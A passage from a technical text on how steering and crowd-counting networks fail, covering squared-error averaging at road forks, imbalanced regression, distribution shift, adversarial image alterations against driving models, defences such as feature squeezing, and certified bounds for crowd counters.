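PilotNet estimates this same quantity directly from the image. If d is 15 metres and x is 0.5 metres, 1/r is about 0.0044, which corresponds to a gentle turn with a radius of 225 metres.

The formula makes some errors easy to predict. If the detector always places the centre line 20 centimetres too far to the left, the car will settle about 20 centimetres left of centre on a straight road. A constant error in a steering regressor also pushes the car sideways until the network's own corrections balance it. But the network learns how strongly to correct, and that strength may vary between scenes, so engineers have to measure where the car ends up.

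Lane detection has a more obvious weakness: it needs a visible lane. Snow, worn paint or a junction can leave it without markings to detect, and shadows or old markings can make it place the lane wrongly. A direct regressor can use other cues. PilotNet, for example, responded to the edges of an unpaved road. NVIDIA's later network combines the two approaches by estimating a path and using a separate controller. A fair comparison of lane detection and direct regression would require driving both on the same road, including stretches with poor markings.

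### Failures that can be predicted and explained

In safety work, a method with a larger average error can still be preferable if engineers know when it will fail. With retrieval, they can calculate the distance from any spot in a building to the nearest stored photograph before a robot goes there. If the photographs are 2 metres apart along a corridor, the position error is at most about 1 metre, provided the system picks the nearest one. It may pick the wrong one if two corridors look alike, and *MERLoc* notes that retrieval by appearance is vulnerable to this. When the system does pick the wrong photograph, an engineer can look at it and often see why.

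A weighted sum is just as easy to inspect. If a counter adds one person for every 800 pixels of foreground, a van that covers 16,000 pixels adds 20 people. Engineers can predict this error and mask out the road. A density network might ignore the van or count it as 50 people, and engineers can't tell which by reading its weights.

Geometric methods can warn of failure in a different way, by returning no pose. When the view has changed too much, Active Search may find too few matches to calculate one, whereas a pose regressor returns a pose for every image, even a photograph of a different city. The warning isn't perfect, since Sattler and colleagues found that Active Search could also return inaccurate poses when the test and training images had little in common.

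None of this makes up for a method that fails too often. For example, a crowd counter based on foreground area undercounts most when the crowd is densest, so it would be dangerous in a packed square even if engineers understood it well.

### Checking one method with another

Developers can use both methods and compare their counts. If a density network is normally within 15 people of the truth and a simpler counter within 25, the two counts should differ by no more than 40. A larger difference means that at least one count is further off than normal, but doesn't show which. The system can then alert a steward to check.

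Agreement between the network and the simple counter is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can miss the same crowd. Suppose the network misses 1 in 100 dangerous crowds and the simple counter misses 10 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same crowd only once in 1,000. But if half of the network's misses happen in fog that also makes the simple counter miss the crowd, both miss at least 5 in 1,000. Two methods that use the same camera will always share some failures, such as those caused by a dirty lens, which is a reason to add a different kind of sensor.

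The check also has to account for the simpler method's weaknesses. A head detector misses many people in a dense crowd, so a density estimate of 900 doesn't suggest an error when the detector finds 300. But if the detector confidently finds 60 heads and the density map sums to 35, the map is probably wrong. A density estimate far above the detector's count is also suspicious in a sparse scene, where the detector is reliable. Checking for such an excess would have exposed the network that found an average of 45 people in Modolo's empty scenes.

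Another option is to limit how far the network's count may differ from the simple counter's. If the simple counter is within 25 people of the true count and the network may change that estimate by at most 30, the final error can't exceed 55. This guarantee holds only while the simple counter's error stays within 25. If the simple counter badly undercounts a packed square, the limit could make the final count far too low even when the network is correct, so the limit should apply only in conditions where the simple method has proved reliable.

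For localisation, the fast regressor can supply a first guess of the pose, which the system then checks geometrically. It projects known 3D points into the image from the estimated pose and counts how many land on matching patches. If enough do, it refines the pose and uses it. If not, the vehicle can try retrieval or slow down while it estimates its movement from its wheels. The threshold should come from tests where the vehicle will operate, including views that have changed since the stored photographs were taken.

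## Predictions pulled towards the average

Some of a regressor's worst errors come from the loss it minimises and would remain even if training worked perfectly. When several steering angles are plausible for the same image, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, which may not be safe. A related effect pulls predictions for rare cases, such as sharp bends and very dense crowds, towards more typical values.

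### The best single guess

Take all the images that a network can't tell apart, so that it has to give them the same prediction a. Their true values y still vary, with mean m. As with the constant baselines earlier, the average squared error over these images has two parts:

E[(y − a)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (m − a)²

where E stands for the average. Expanding the square also gives 2(m − a) · E[y − m], but this is zero because differences from the mean cancel out. The choice of a affects only the last term, so the error is lowest when a = m. Statisticians call m the conditional mean, because it is the mean for images of a given appearance.

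For absolute error, raising the prediction a by a tiny amount increases the error by that amount for every true value below a and decreases it by the same amount for every true value above a. Raising a therefore reduces the average error as long as more than half of the true values lie above it, and lowering a does so as long as more than half lie below it. The best prediction is the conditional median, the value in the middle.

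### A fork in the road

Suppose a road forks, and half of the drivers steer 15 degrees left (−15) and half steer 15 degrees right. The image is the same in both cases.

| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (between the roads) | 225 | 15° |
| 5° | 250 | 15° |
| 15° to either side | 450 | 15° |

A network that picks one road is exactly right half the time and wrong by 30 degrees the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 900) / 2 = 450. Training with squared error therefore favours driving between the roads. Testing with RMSE has the same fault, because it ranks a network that always takes one of the roads below one that hits the barrier.

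If half the drivers steer to −15 and half to 15, every prediction between those values has the same mean absolute error, 15, so training on absolute error doesn't favour either road. If 60% of the drivers go left, the median is −15, and a network trained on absolute error should take the left road. The mean is then −3, so a network trained on squared error should still steer between the roads.

Henning points out in *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash* that a network can fail this way even when its mean squared error is close to zero. For example, if one frame in 10,000 shows such a fork and the network predicts all the others perfectly, its RMSE is 0.15 degrees.

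### Testing outputs that allow two answers

*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of output, starting with an artificial problem in which half of the true values lay near x³ − 50 and half near x³ + 50, where x is the input.

One network output only the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, which is equivalent to training with squared error. It predicted x³, the midpoint between the two groups of data, where there were almost no data. A second network also output the width of the curve, and it drew a much wider curve around the same midpoint. A third network used a normalizing flow, a formula that reshapes a simple bell curve into a more complicated one, and adjusted the formula for each input. This network recovered both groups.

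With 50 training points, the fixed-width network had a mean squared error of 2,564. This was close to 2,509, the lowest error possible for a single prediction, which comes from predicting the exact midpoint. However, almost none of the network's predictions were near a true value.

The team then trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the Udacity driving data, ten times for each kind of output. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability density to the driver's actual angle:

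| Output | Score on held-out frames | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | −2.00 | 0.05 |
| Learned width | −2.76 | 0.09 |
| Normalizing flow | −2.91 | 0.10 |

Learning the width roughly doubled the typical density at the driver's angle. The flow added another 16%, but that gain is only about one standard error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that error size varies between frames, but weak evidence that the Udacity recordings contain many forks. Cervera and colleagues also scored only recorded frames, so they did not show that a flow would steer a car more safely.

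### Ways to choose a road

The simplest remedy is to give the network a navigation command, such as "left", during training and in use. This separates the images of the fork into two groups. The mean for the "left" group is −15 degrees, so minimising squared error gives a correct steering angle again. The command has to arrive at the right moment, and it doesn't settle every choice. On a road with no junction, for example, a car may be able to pass a parked van on either side or brake behind it. Henning argues that navigation and planning reduce the risk without fixing its cause. This is true in the van example, but where a command fully determines the road, the average is a correct answer. PilotNet's developers avoided much of the problem by removing lane changes and turns from the training data.

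Another option is a mixture output, in which the network describes several bell curves at once:

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ · N(y; μₖ, σₖ²)

Here N is a bell curve with centre μₖ and width σₖ, and the weights wₖ add up to one. At the fork, the network could output one curve centred at −15 and another at 15, each with a weight of 0.5. The controller then has to pick one, because the mean of the whole mixture is still zero, and keep to its choice. If it picked at random 20 times a second, it would turn the wheel left and right equally often, and the car would still head for the barrier. Developers must also decide how many curves to allow, and training may leave some of them unused.

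Binned outputs turn the task into classification, with the range of angles divided into intervals. The network gives each interval a probability, so it can assign high probabilities to two distant intervals and low ones to those between. However, binning introduces rounding error. With 5-degree bins, the centre of the correct bin can be 2.5 degrees from the true angle, which exceeds the 1.6-degree tolerance derived earlier for a constant steering-wheel error at 72 km/h. Narrower bins reduce the rounding error but leave fewer training examples in each. The usual classification loss also penalises a miss by one bin as much as a miss by ten.

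Networks that plan a path can use a generative model, which produces a different plausible path each time it runs. A diffusion model, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them into a path over several steps. Generating the path as a whole keeps its points consistent. Cervera and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial problem that has two outputs. The distribution of each output looks like a single bell curve, but the pairs fall into two separate groups. A model that predicts the outputs independently can combine a value from one group with a value from the other. A path predicted this way could start on the left road and end on the right.

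Generative models take more computation, and the system still has to choose among the paths they produce. Cervera and colleagues add that flows need more memory, are harder to train and probably need more data. On a simple problem with one correct answer and 20 training points, the flow scored worse than the fixed-width output (3.43 against 2.70, where lower is better).

### Does classification help regression?

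Some researchers also sort values into groups when there is only one right answer. In *Leveraging Group Classification with Descending Soft Labeling for Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Pu, Xu and colleagues (2025) put nearby labels into the same group and use several specialised regressors to handle the groups. Their training labels also give partial credit to neighbouring groups. In a crowd counter, for example, the label for a photograph of 450 people might give most of the credit to the group for 400 to 500 and some to the groups on either side. Pu, Xu and colleagues report that the method works on several real datasets. A plausible reason is that a regressor for dense crowds no longer has to fit the many sparse images as well.

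Classification can also make predictions worse. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) found that methods designed for classification with rare categories often did worse than plain regression. They say this is because classifiers lose information about which labels are close together and cannot predict values missing from their training data. Pu and colleagues restore some of that information by giving partial credit to neighbouring groups.

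The crowd-counting evidence is mixed. S-DCNet sorts image features into ranges of counts. In tests by Shivapuja and colleagues, its MAE on ShanghaiTech A was 61.3, compared with a published 64.1 for DM-Count. On UCF-QNRF, its MAE was 214.7, compared with 85.9 for DM-Count. The two networks differ in many other ways, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the ranges.

### How rare values become ordinary ones

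A dense crowd is hard to count because people hide one another, so even the best estimate from the image is noisy. Suppose that crowds in a collection have a mean count μ and standard deviation s, and that the image alone gives an estimate x with random errors of standard deviation n. The best straight-line correction of x under squared error is

prediction = μ + k(x − μ), with k = s² / (s² + n²)

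If μ and s are both 500 and n is 250, then k is 0.8. The average prediction for a crowd of 3,000 is 500 + 0.8 × 2,500 = 2,500, which is 500 too low. For a crowd of 100 it is 180, which is 80 too high. Steering predictions for bends in fog or darkness are pulled towards the average in the same way. If steering angles average zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the image shows the required angle to within 5 degrees, the average prediction for a bend that needs 40 degrees is 32. That 8-degree shortfall is close to the earlier limit of 9.2 degrees at the steering wheel for 30 km/h.

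A separate cause is the scarcity of some training examples. Sharp bends are rare in the Udacity training frames, so they contribute little to the training loss, and a network may never learn what they look like. Yang and colleagues found this effect in the features of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Because the network had seen so few pictures of small children, its average features for age 30, one of the most common ages, were more similar to those for age 1 than to those for age 17.

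### Undercounting then and now

An early example is *CrowdNet* (Boominathan, Kruthiventi and Babu, 2016), which trained a density-map network on 40 photographs at a time from a collection of 50 and tested it on the other ten. The network tended to undercount crowds of more than 2,500 people, and the paper suggests that the training set contained too few images of such crowds. When dense patches were sampled more often, the MAE on the hardest ten photographs fell from 725 to 645. This supports the explanation, but the change also nearly doubled the total number of training patches, and most of the error remained.

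Some current counting models undercount large crowds. *CrowdCue* (2026) describes a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Its mean absolute error is 9 people for crowds of up to 50, 53 for crowds of 200 to 500 and 449 for crowds of more than 1,000, which it systematically undercounts. The paper attributes the undercounting to the model having no density map to add up, so a scarcity of training examples may not be the main reason.

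Other counters err in the opposite direction. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* tested three models on footage of the Hajj without training them on it. Two that detect whole people found 28% and 54% of the true count overall, while APGCC, which predicts a point for each head, reported more than twice the true count. But APGCC was the most accurate on frames with 300 to 1,000 people, with an MAE of 115, against more than 300 for the other two. *Model Capacity Frontier* found that DM-Count was about 6% too low on five patches of medium density and 27% too high on four dense ones. Predictions are pulled towards the crowds that were common in training, so a network trained on even denser scenes could overcount. With only four dense patches, though, the overcount may have another explanation.

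An undercount can also occur because some people are not visible. *Crowd Detection Using Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery* describes a detector that found only 39% of the people in images containing more than 800, and attributes this to people blocking one another from view. *L2HCount* (2025) treats dense crowds as a different kind of scene from sparse ones, because heads that are clearly visible in sparse crowds are heavily hidden in dense ones, and it simulates dense crowds for training.

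### Giving rare values more weight

Yang and colleagues named the general problem deep imbalanced regression, which means learning from data in which some values are rare or missing and then predicting well over the whole range. A label that occurs only once is easier to learn if many other examples have similar labels, because a network can learn about crowds of 1,010 from photographs of crowds of 1,000. The obvious remedy, weighting each training example by one over the frequency of its label, ignores these neighbouring labels.

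Label distribution smoothing (LDS) accounts for this by blurring the frequencies before calculating the weights:

p̃(y′) = Σ_y k(y, y′) · p(y), with weight = 1 / p̃(y′)

Here p(y) is the number of examples with label y, and k is a bell curve that gives nearby labels more influence. In the age network, error had a correlation of −0.47 with the raw frequency of each age and −0.83 with the blurred frequency, so the blurred frequency is a much better guide to where the network makes larger errors. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) reports that the weights grow without limit for very isolated labels, so developers have to cap them separately for each dataset.

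Feature distribution smoothing (FDS) works inside the network. It calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ (how the features vary together) for each range of labels, blurs both across neighbouring ranges, and adjusts each image's features z to match the result:

z̃ = Σ̃^(1/2) · Σ^(−1/2) · (z − μ) + μ̃

A tilde marks the blurred versions. The adjustment should stop the features of small children from resembling those of 30-year-olds. Developers can remove it after training.

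The table shows the average error in years on two face datasets. Common ages have more than 100 training images each, and rare ages have fewer than 20. "Weights" means weighting each age by one over the square root of its frequency, which is milder than weighting by one over the frequency.

| Collection | Method | All | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI | Plain | 8.06 | 7.23 | 26.33 |
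| IMDB-WIKI | Weights | 7.87 | 7.24 | 22.76 |
| IMDB-WIKI | Weights, LDS and FDS | 7.78 | 7.20 | 22.19 |
| AgeDB | Plain | 7.77 | 6.62 | 13.67 |
| AgeDB | Weights | 7.81 | 7.16 | 11.20 |
| AgeDB | Weights, LDS and FDS | 7.55 | 7.01 | 10.79 |

The error on rare ages fell by 16% on IMDB-WIKI and 21% on AgeDB, but simple weighting accounts for about 86% of the improvement on each dataset. The smoothing methods helped more with ages that had been removed entirely from the training data. The error fell from 16.1 to 13.7 years for missing ages that lay between ages in the training data, and from 18.2 to 17.0 years for those outside the training range.

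Later methods mostly try to organise the features better. *RankSim* (2022) uses the relationships between distant labels as well as neighbouring ones. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) describes ConR as penalising a network for giving similar features to images with very different labels. *Dist Loss* (2024) instead compares the overall spread of the predictions with that of the labels. Too narrow a spread is a sign of the pull towards the average, but widening it helps only if the images with high labels get the high predictions.

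Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, retested six methods on nine sets of sensor readings, such as heart rate and air pollution. Four of the six improved on a plain network when every part of the range counted equally, while RnC, one of the other two, was much worse. They also trained each model ten times from different random starting points and found that results varied most where data were scarcest, even for the best methods. A single training run is therefore poor evidence of an improvement on rare values. Sensor readings differ from the images used in steering and crowd counting, but the published evidence on images comes mainly from age estimation, which also differs from those tasks.

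### The price of accuracy on rare values

In the crowd example, suppose that developers add dense photographs until the training counts have a mean and standard deviation of 1,000. The best k rises from 0.8 to 0.94. If the venue's crowds stay as they were, the results are:

| Training counts | RMSE on all crowds | Average prediction for 3,000 people | RMSE for 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the venue | 224 | 2,500 | 539 |
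| More dense crowds | 239 | 2,882 | 263 |

The error on the dense crowd halves, but the overall error rises by 7%. It has to rise, because the original predictor already had the lowest squared error for the venue's usual crowds. The new predictor gives more weight to the noisy image, which helps with unusual crowds but adds noise to the predictions for ordinary ones.

Real networks often show the same trade-off. On AgeDB, weighting and smoothing raised the error on common ages from 6.62 to 7.01 years. The overall error still fell, partly because Yang and colleagues had balanced the test set across ages. On a test set with the usual mix of ages, it could have risen. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) compares the two smoothing methods, LDS and FDS. The RMSE of LDS was 7% lower than that of FDS on rare values, but 18% higher on common values and 7% higher overall.

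The trade-off isn't universal, because a plain network may also be far from the best possible predictor. When Shivapuja and colleagues sampled crowd sizes more evenly on UCF-QNRF, the MAE of the crowd counter BL fell from 98.3 to 91.1, while DM-Count's rose from 94.5 to 103.8. Developers who choose between such versions by overall MAE instead of the error in each range will tend to reject those that are slightly less accurate on ordinary crowds but much more accurate on dangerous ones.

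### Ambiguity and scarcity

More data of the same kind can fix scarcity but not ambiguity. A million more photographs of the fork would only give a more precise estimate of the average of left and right. Weighting the examples doesn't help either. If each left turn counts twice as much as each right turn, the mean moves from zero to −5 degrees, which is still between the roads. The network needs new information, such as the route, or an output that can represent both roads.

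Both problems can occur in dense crowds. Training on more photographs can teach a network what packed heads look like, but it can't reveal people who are completely hidden. To account for them, a venue needs a higher camera, a second viewpoint or a count from the gates.

To distinguish a shortage of dense photographs from ambiguity in the images, developers can train on a quarter, a half and all of their dense photographs, with several runs of each, and test every run on the same held-out dense crowds. If the error is still falling between the half and the full set, collecting more photographs should help. If it has levelled off, the cause may be ambiguity, although a network that is too small or labels that miss people can produce the same result. Developers can narrow down the cause by showing several careful annotators some of the images with the largest errors. If the annotators can't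 agree on the count at the camera's resolution, more training photographs from the same camera are unlikely to resolve the ambiguity.

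## Unfamiliar scenes and deliberately altered images

Most of the error figures so far come from test images that closely resemble the training images, but the images a camera captures in use may differ from them. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. The remedy depends on whether the shift affects the appearance of the scene, the range of target values, or the relationship between an image and its target value.

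### What can shift

| What changes | Crowd counter | Steering network |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Fog settles over a square that still holds 400 people | A new camera shows the same bend in duller colours |
| Range of values | A counter trained on crowds of up to 1,000 meets one of 5,000 | A network trained on motorways meets a hairpin bend |
| Link between image and value | A technician zooms in, so the same part of the picture covers less ground | The camera moves from a car to a taller van |

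A changed link is the easiest to overlook because the picture can look normal. Suppose a system counts the people in a marked part of the picture and divides by the 50 square metres of ground it covers. With 100 people there, it correctly reports 2 people per square metre. If a technician zooms in until the marked part covers only 25 square metres, 100 people in it means 4 per square metre. The system still counts them correctly but divides by 50, so it reports 2.

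For steering, take a camera at height h above flat ground, pointing at the horizon. A point d metres ahead and x metres to the side appears u = fx/d pixels from the middle of the picture and v = fh/d pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. On a bend of radius r, x is about d²/2r, which gives

u · v = f² · h / (2r)

The shape of the bend in the picture therefore depends only on h/r. A bend with a 50-metre radius, seen from a van's camera at a height of 1.8 metres, has the same shape as a bend with a 33-metre radius seen from a car's camera at 1.2 metres. A network trained on images from the car that uses this shape to estimate curvature would steer the van 50% too sharply. Other cues, such as the apparent width of the lane, might partly correct the error.

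More varied training images can often prepare a network for a change in appearance. If the range of values changes, the network needs training examples of the new values, because its predictions are otherwise pulled towards the old average. For example, the predictor described earlier, which kept 80% of each difference from a mean of 500, would predict 4,100 for a crowd of 5,000. If the link between image and value changes because the camera has moved, more images from the old position only reinforce the old relationship, so developers have to measure the new position or collect new labels.

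Shifts often occur together. When a drone climbs, each head appears smaller, more people come into view and each pixel covers more ground.

### Crowd counters away from home

Chen, Xia and Wang (2026), in *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting*, distinguish three ways to train a crowd counter. In ordinary supervised training, developers assume that the training and test images come from the same source. In domain adaptation, they also train on images from the new setting, with few labels or none. In domain generalisation, they have no images from the new setting. A venue with a fixed camera can record unlabelled video for weeks before an event, so adaptation is realistic. A team flying a drone over an unplanned gathering has to rely on generalisation.

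The table compares MAE at home and away. *DSGC-Net* (2025) supplies the home figures, and *L2HCount* supplies those for counters trained on sparser crowds:

| Counter | Training images | ShanghaiTech A | UCF-QNRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGC-Net | Same dataset as the test | 48.9 | 79.3 |
| ChfL | Sparser dataset | 234.0 | 330.2 |
| ChfL | Sparser dataset, then a few images from the test's dataset | 142.5 | 309.3 |
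| MPCount | Sparser dataset | 178.0 | 337.1 |
| L2HCount | Sparser dataset | 136.9 | 272.3 |

Even the best counter tested outside its training dataset has about three times the error of DSGC-Net. Differences in network design may explain part of the gap, but the shift in data alone can increase error by a comparable amount. In Modolo's tests, training the same network design on computer-generated scenes instead of ShanghaiTech A roughly quadrupled the error in counting people.

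A few images from the new setting reduced ChfL's error by 39% on ShanghaiTech A but by only 6% on UCF-QNRF. UCF-QNRF contains far larger crowds, so a few images probably represent it poorly. A few labelled frames might help more with a single fixed camera, because its images vary much less.

Chen and colleagues point out that a single training set usually mixes several kinds of scene. During training, they sort its images into hidden groups and use the groups to separate what a crowd looks like from the style of the picture. After training, the counter uses only the crowd features. They report clear gains on difficult transfers, such as from the Shanghai streets of ShanghaiTech B to UCF-QNRF.

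No method is best for every shift. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) tests transfers between crowd datasets, between stadiums and streets, and between snow and fog. Its adaptation method had the lowest error from ShanghaiTech Part B to Part A, but two other methods did better from A to B. Its second method, which uses no target images, did better than MPCount from fog to snow but worse from snow to fog. Published rankings are therefore a weak guide to which counter will suit a particular venue, and developers need labelled test images from the camera they plan to use.

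### Blur, noise and poor light from a drone

Datasets differ from one another in many ways at once. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie, 2026) kept the scenes fixed and changed only the picture quality. It tested CSRNet on 750 frames of drone video, degraded by sensor noise, motion blur, low light or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

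They also tested adaptation without labels. CSRNet's internal features have a certain average and spread in the training images, and a step called batch normalisation rescales them accordingly. A method called TENT recalculates these statistics from the incoming video, then adjusts the rescaling to make the predictions more confident. The table shows the MAE, averaged over the four kinds of corruption:

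| Severity | Unchanged network | With TENT |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 36.9 | 33.7 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 46.4 |
| 3 | 96.1 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 104.9 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 112.0 | 76.7 |

Even the mildest level of corruption doubled the unchanged network's error, an increase about half as large as at the worst level. Developers who test only with extreme blur or darkness could miss how much error mild corruption causes. At level 3, motion blur produced the highest MAE (115.8) and JPEG compression the lowest (80.4).

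AllGhayth and colleagues report that adaptation removed 31–49% of the error caused by the shift, but they divide by the total error, which includes the counter's error of 36.9 people on clean video. TENT removed 97% of the error that the shift added at level 1 and 47% at level 5. Most of the gain came from recalculating the statistics. A simpler method that only recalculates them had an MAE of 54.2 at level 3, slightly better than TENT.

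Adaptation can also increase error. On uncorrupted video, one of the five TENT runs had an MAE of 64.7, compared with 36.9 for the unchanged network. AllGhayth and colleagues still recommend adapting all the time and monitoring the worst runs, because adaptation was better on average in every condition they tried.

They had hoped to switch adaptation on only when needed, by measuring how far the network's internal statistics had shifted. Measured from zero, the shift in low light was about 30 times as large as the shift with JPEG compression, yet the unchanged network's error was lower in low light (81.2) than with JPEG compression (87.5). With the limit they chose, adaptation stayed off for both compression and blur. The team concludes that the size of a shift does not predict the harm. Five conditions are too few to show that this holds in general, and a limit just above the score for clean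 video would have caught all four corruptions.

Another idea was to compare a counter's totals with the movement in the video. People don't appear or vanish between frames, so a disagreement might reveal the counter's error. This didn't help, because the check can't detect a counter that misses the same fraction of people in every frame. Suppose 20 people walk into an area that held 200, and the counter finds only half of the people in each frame. It reports a rise from 100 to 110, and the movement calculated from its own density map also comes to 10 people, so the two agree.

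The team also tested a retrained CSRNet on unfamiliar drone scenes without adding any corruption. In frames with more than 291 people, it undercounted by 195 on average. Adaptation reduced the shortfall to 98, still almost five times the tolerance of 20 used in the earlier example. The paper's figures for this test are inconsistent. It reports an error 48 people above the validation error of 14.6, or about 63 in total, but its errors by crowd size average about 145.

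AllGhayth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one counter, on one drone dataset, without footage from a real venue. The test of their alarm for dangerous inflow included only two dangerous episodes. The alarm gave 4.4 seconds' warning of one, missed the other, and raised many false alarms. The system also can't yet give density in people per square metre.

### Rain and fog on the road

Zhong and colleagues tested steering networks in a similar way, on images from Udacity's driving simulator. They created versions of each image with artificial rain or fog and checked whether the steering prediction stayed within the tolerance from DeepTest. They called an image weak if fewer than 75% of its versions, including the original, passed.

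An image counts as weak once slightly more than a quarter of its versions fail. Of the images that the Epoch network handled correctly in clear weather, 45.8% were weak, so a correct prediction in clear weather was poor evidence that Epoch could steer through the same scene in rain. The 45.8% is the share of these images that were weak, not the rate at which rain and fog caused failures.

Epoch was also the worst of the three networks. In random samples of images, 59% were weak for Epoch, 24% for PilotNet and 18% for Chauffeur. The samples seem to include some images that the networks already got wrong in clear weather, and the percentages are only roughly comparable because a less accurate network gets a wider tolerance. Software added the weather to simulator images, which leaves out effects such as drops on the lens and reflections from a wet road.

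### Changes made on purpose

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. With a classifier, the alteration succeeds if the label flips, for instance from "stop sign" to "speed limit". A regressor has no label to flip, and almost any change to the image moves its output a little. Success therefore has to be a matter of size:

|f(x + η) − f(x)| > Δ, where no pixel of η exceeds ε

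Here f(x) is the prediction for image x, η is the alteration, ε limits how visible the alteration is, and Δ is the smallest deviation that counts as a success. For safety, Δ should be based on the tolerance. Some researchers measure the deviation from the true value instead of from f(x).

A simple model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. If the output is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights wᵢ, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the output by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the output by only ε √(Σ wᵢ²). If the weights are equal, the worst case is √n times the typical one, or about 390 times for an image with 153,600 values.

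In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) found a gap of the same order in a version of PilotNet whose steering output normally runs from −1 to 1. They compared random noise with alterations calculated for each image and with a single "universal" alteration applied to every image. The table shows the average change in steering, as reported in the paper's 2023 revision. A strength of 1 appears to mean one brightness step out of 255.

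| Strength | Random noise | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

At strength 1, the image-specific alteration had about 240 times the effect of random noise, and the simulated car left the road within seconds. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how a network will respond to a deliberate change. The universal alteration was weaker, and its effect levelled off above a strength of 1, but an attacker can prepare it from recorded driving and then use it without access to the live images.

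The best-known figure in this field is less alarming than it sounds. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, altered 100 Udacity images and increased the squared error of Epoch's steering by a factor of up to 69. The square root gives the increase in the error itself:

| Image | Increase in squared error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
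| 90th percentile | 20.9 times | 4.6 times |
| Maximum | 69 times | 8.3 times |

A ratio such as "69 times" can also be large because the original error was tiny, so it does not convey the size of the new error. Before the alteration, no image had a squared error above 0.002, although the network's mean squared error in cross-validation was 0.03. Afterwards the largest squared error was 0.014, still below that mean. If a label of 1 means 25 degrees, the largest error rose from about 1.1 to 3.0 degrees. An error of 3 degrees could still matter at speed. These values are uncertain, because one example in the paper has a squared error of 0.05, which contradicts the stated maximum.

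Researchers continue to find stronger alterations. *UniAda* (2026) describes a universal alteration that targets steering and acceleration together. On three driving networks, it caused 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more steering error than the next-best method.

### Defences that work against some changes

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested five kinds of alteration on Epoch, PilotNet and an adapted VGG-16 in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They counted an alteration as successful if it caused a deviation above 0.3. When the alterations were tailored to the network, the weakest kind succeeded on 16% to 59% of images, depending on the network, and the other four on more than 90%. Some of these alterations were far larger than those of Wu and colleagues; one method could change a pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

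Alterations designed for one network succeeded on another only about 4% of the time on average, although one combination reached 30%. Deng and colleagues recommend keeping the details of a driving network secret, but their success threshold makes this protection look stronger than it is. If a steering value of 1 means 25 degrees, their threshold of 0.3 is 7.5 degrees, so an alteration that moved the steering by 5 degrees would count as a failure. At 72 km/h, a constant 5-degree error would exceed the tolerance derived earlier, whether it applied to the road wheels or the steering wheel.

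The team tried four defences:

- *Adversarial training* adds altered images to the training data. It reduced the success of the weakest alteration on Epoch from 59% to 39%, but the strongest ones still succeeded almost every time.
- *Defensive distillation* trains a second network to match the outputs and internal features of the first. It reduced the weakest alteration's success on Epoch to about 10% and also helped against one other kind.
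- *Monitoring the computer* looks for the extra work of calculating an alteration inside the car. A universal alteration prepared in advance adds almost no work, so this defence misses it.
- *Feature squeezing* compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy, which has fewer colours or some smoothing. A large difference suggests that someone has altered the image.

Feature squeezing covered the widest range of alterations. At its best setting, it detected 78% of the alterations and raised false alarms on 5% of normal images. At 20 frames a second, that averages one false alarm a second, so a car couldn't brake at each one. Requiring several alarms in a row before braking would help if false alarms were scattered, but consecutive frames look alike and may all trigger one.

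Deng and colleagues did not test alterations designed to evade feature squeezing. They knew of a method for making them but considered it too slow for live driving because it took 20 to 30 seconds for one small image of a digit. That objection is weaker for universal alterations, which an attacker can prepare beforehand.

### What a certified bound guarantees

Testing a defence against known alterations does not show whether a new one would defeat it. A certified bound instead covers every alteration up to a stated size. *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (Qiming Wu, 2024) calculated such bounds for the 2016 density network of Zhang and colleagues.

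The calculation replaces each pixel value with a range, such as 100 to 102 instead of 101, and then works out each layer's output range from the previous layer's. If each input to a weighted sum can vary by ε in either direction, the sum can vary by up to ε Σ|wᵢ| in either direction. The last layer gives lower and upper bounds for every cell of the density map, and adding these up gives lower and upper bounds on the count. If the bounds for a photograph are 380 and 450 people, no alteration that keeps every pixel within its range can push the predicted count outside them.

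The range is usually much wider than necessary because the calculation treats the inputs to each layer as if they could vary independently, and the excess width multiplies over many layers. Suppose two units both copy a pixel whose value lies between 100 and 102, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −2 to 2.

In the table, the first row is the ordinary MAE. The other rows show the average of the largest errors that the bounds allow, for an ordinary network and for one that Wu trained to have tight bounds:

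| Largest change per pixel | Part A, ordinary | Part A, trained for bounds | Part B, ordinary | Part B, trained for bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 121 | 25 | 35 |
| 1 step of 255 | 2,968 | 157 | 667 | 39 |
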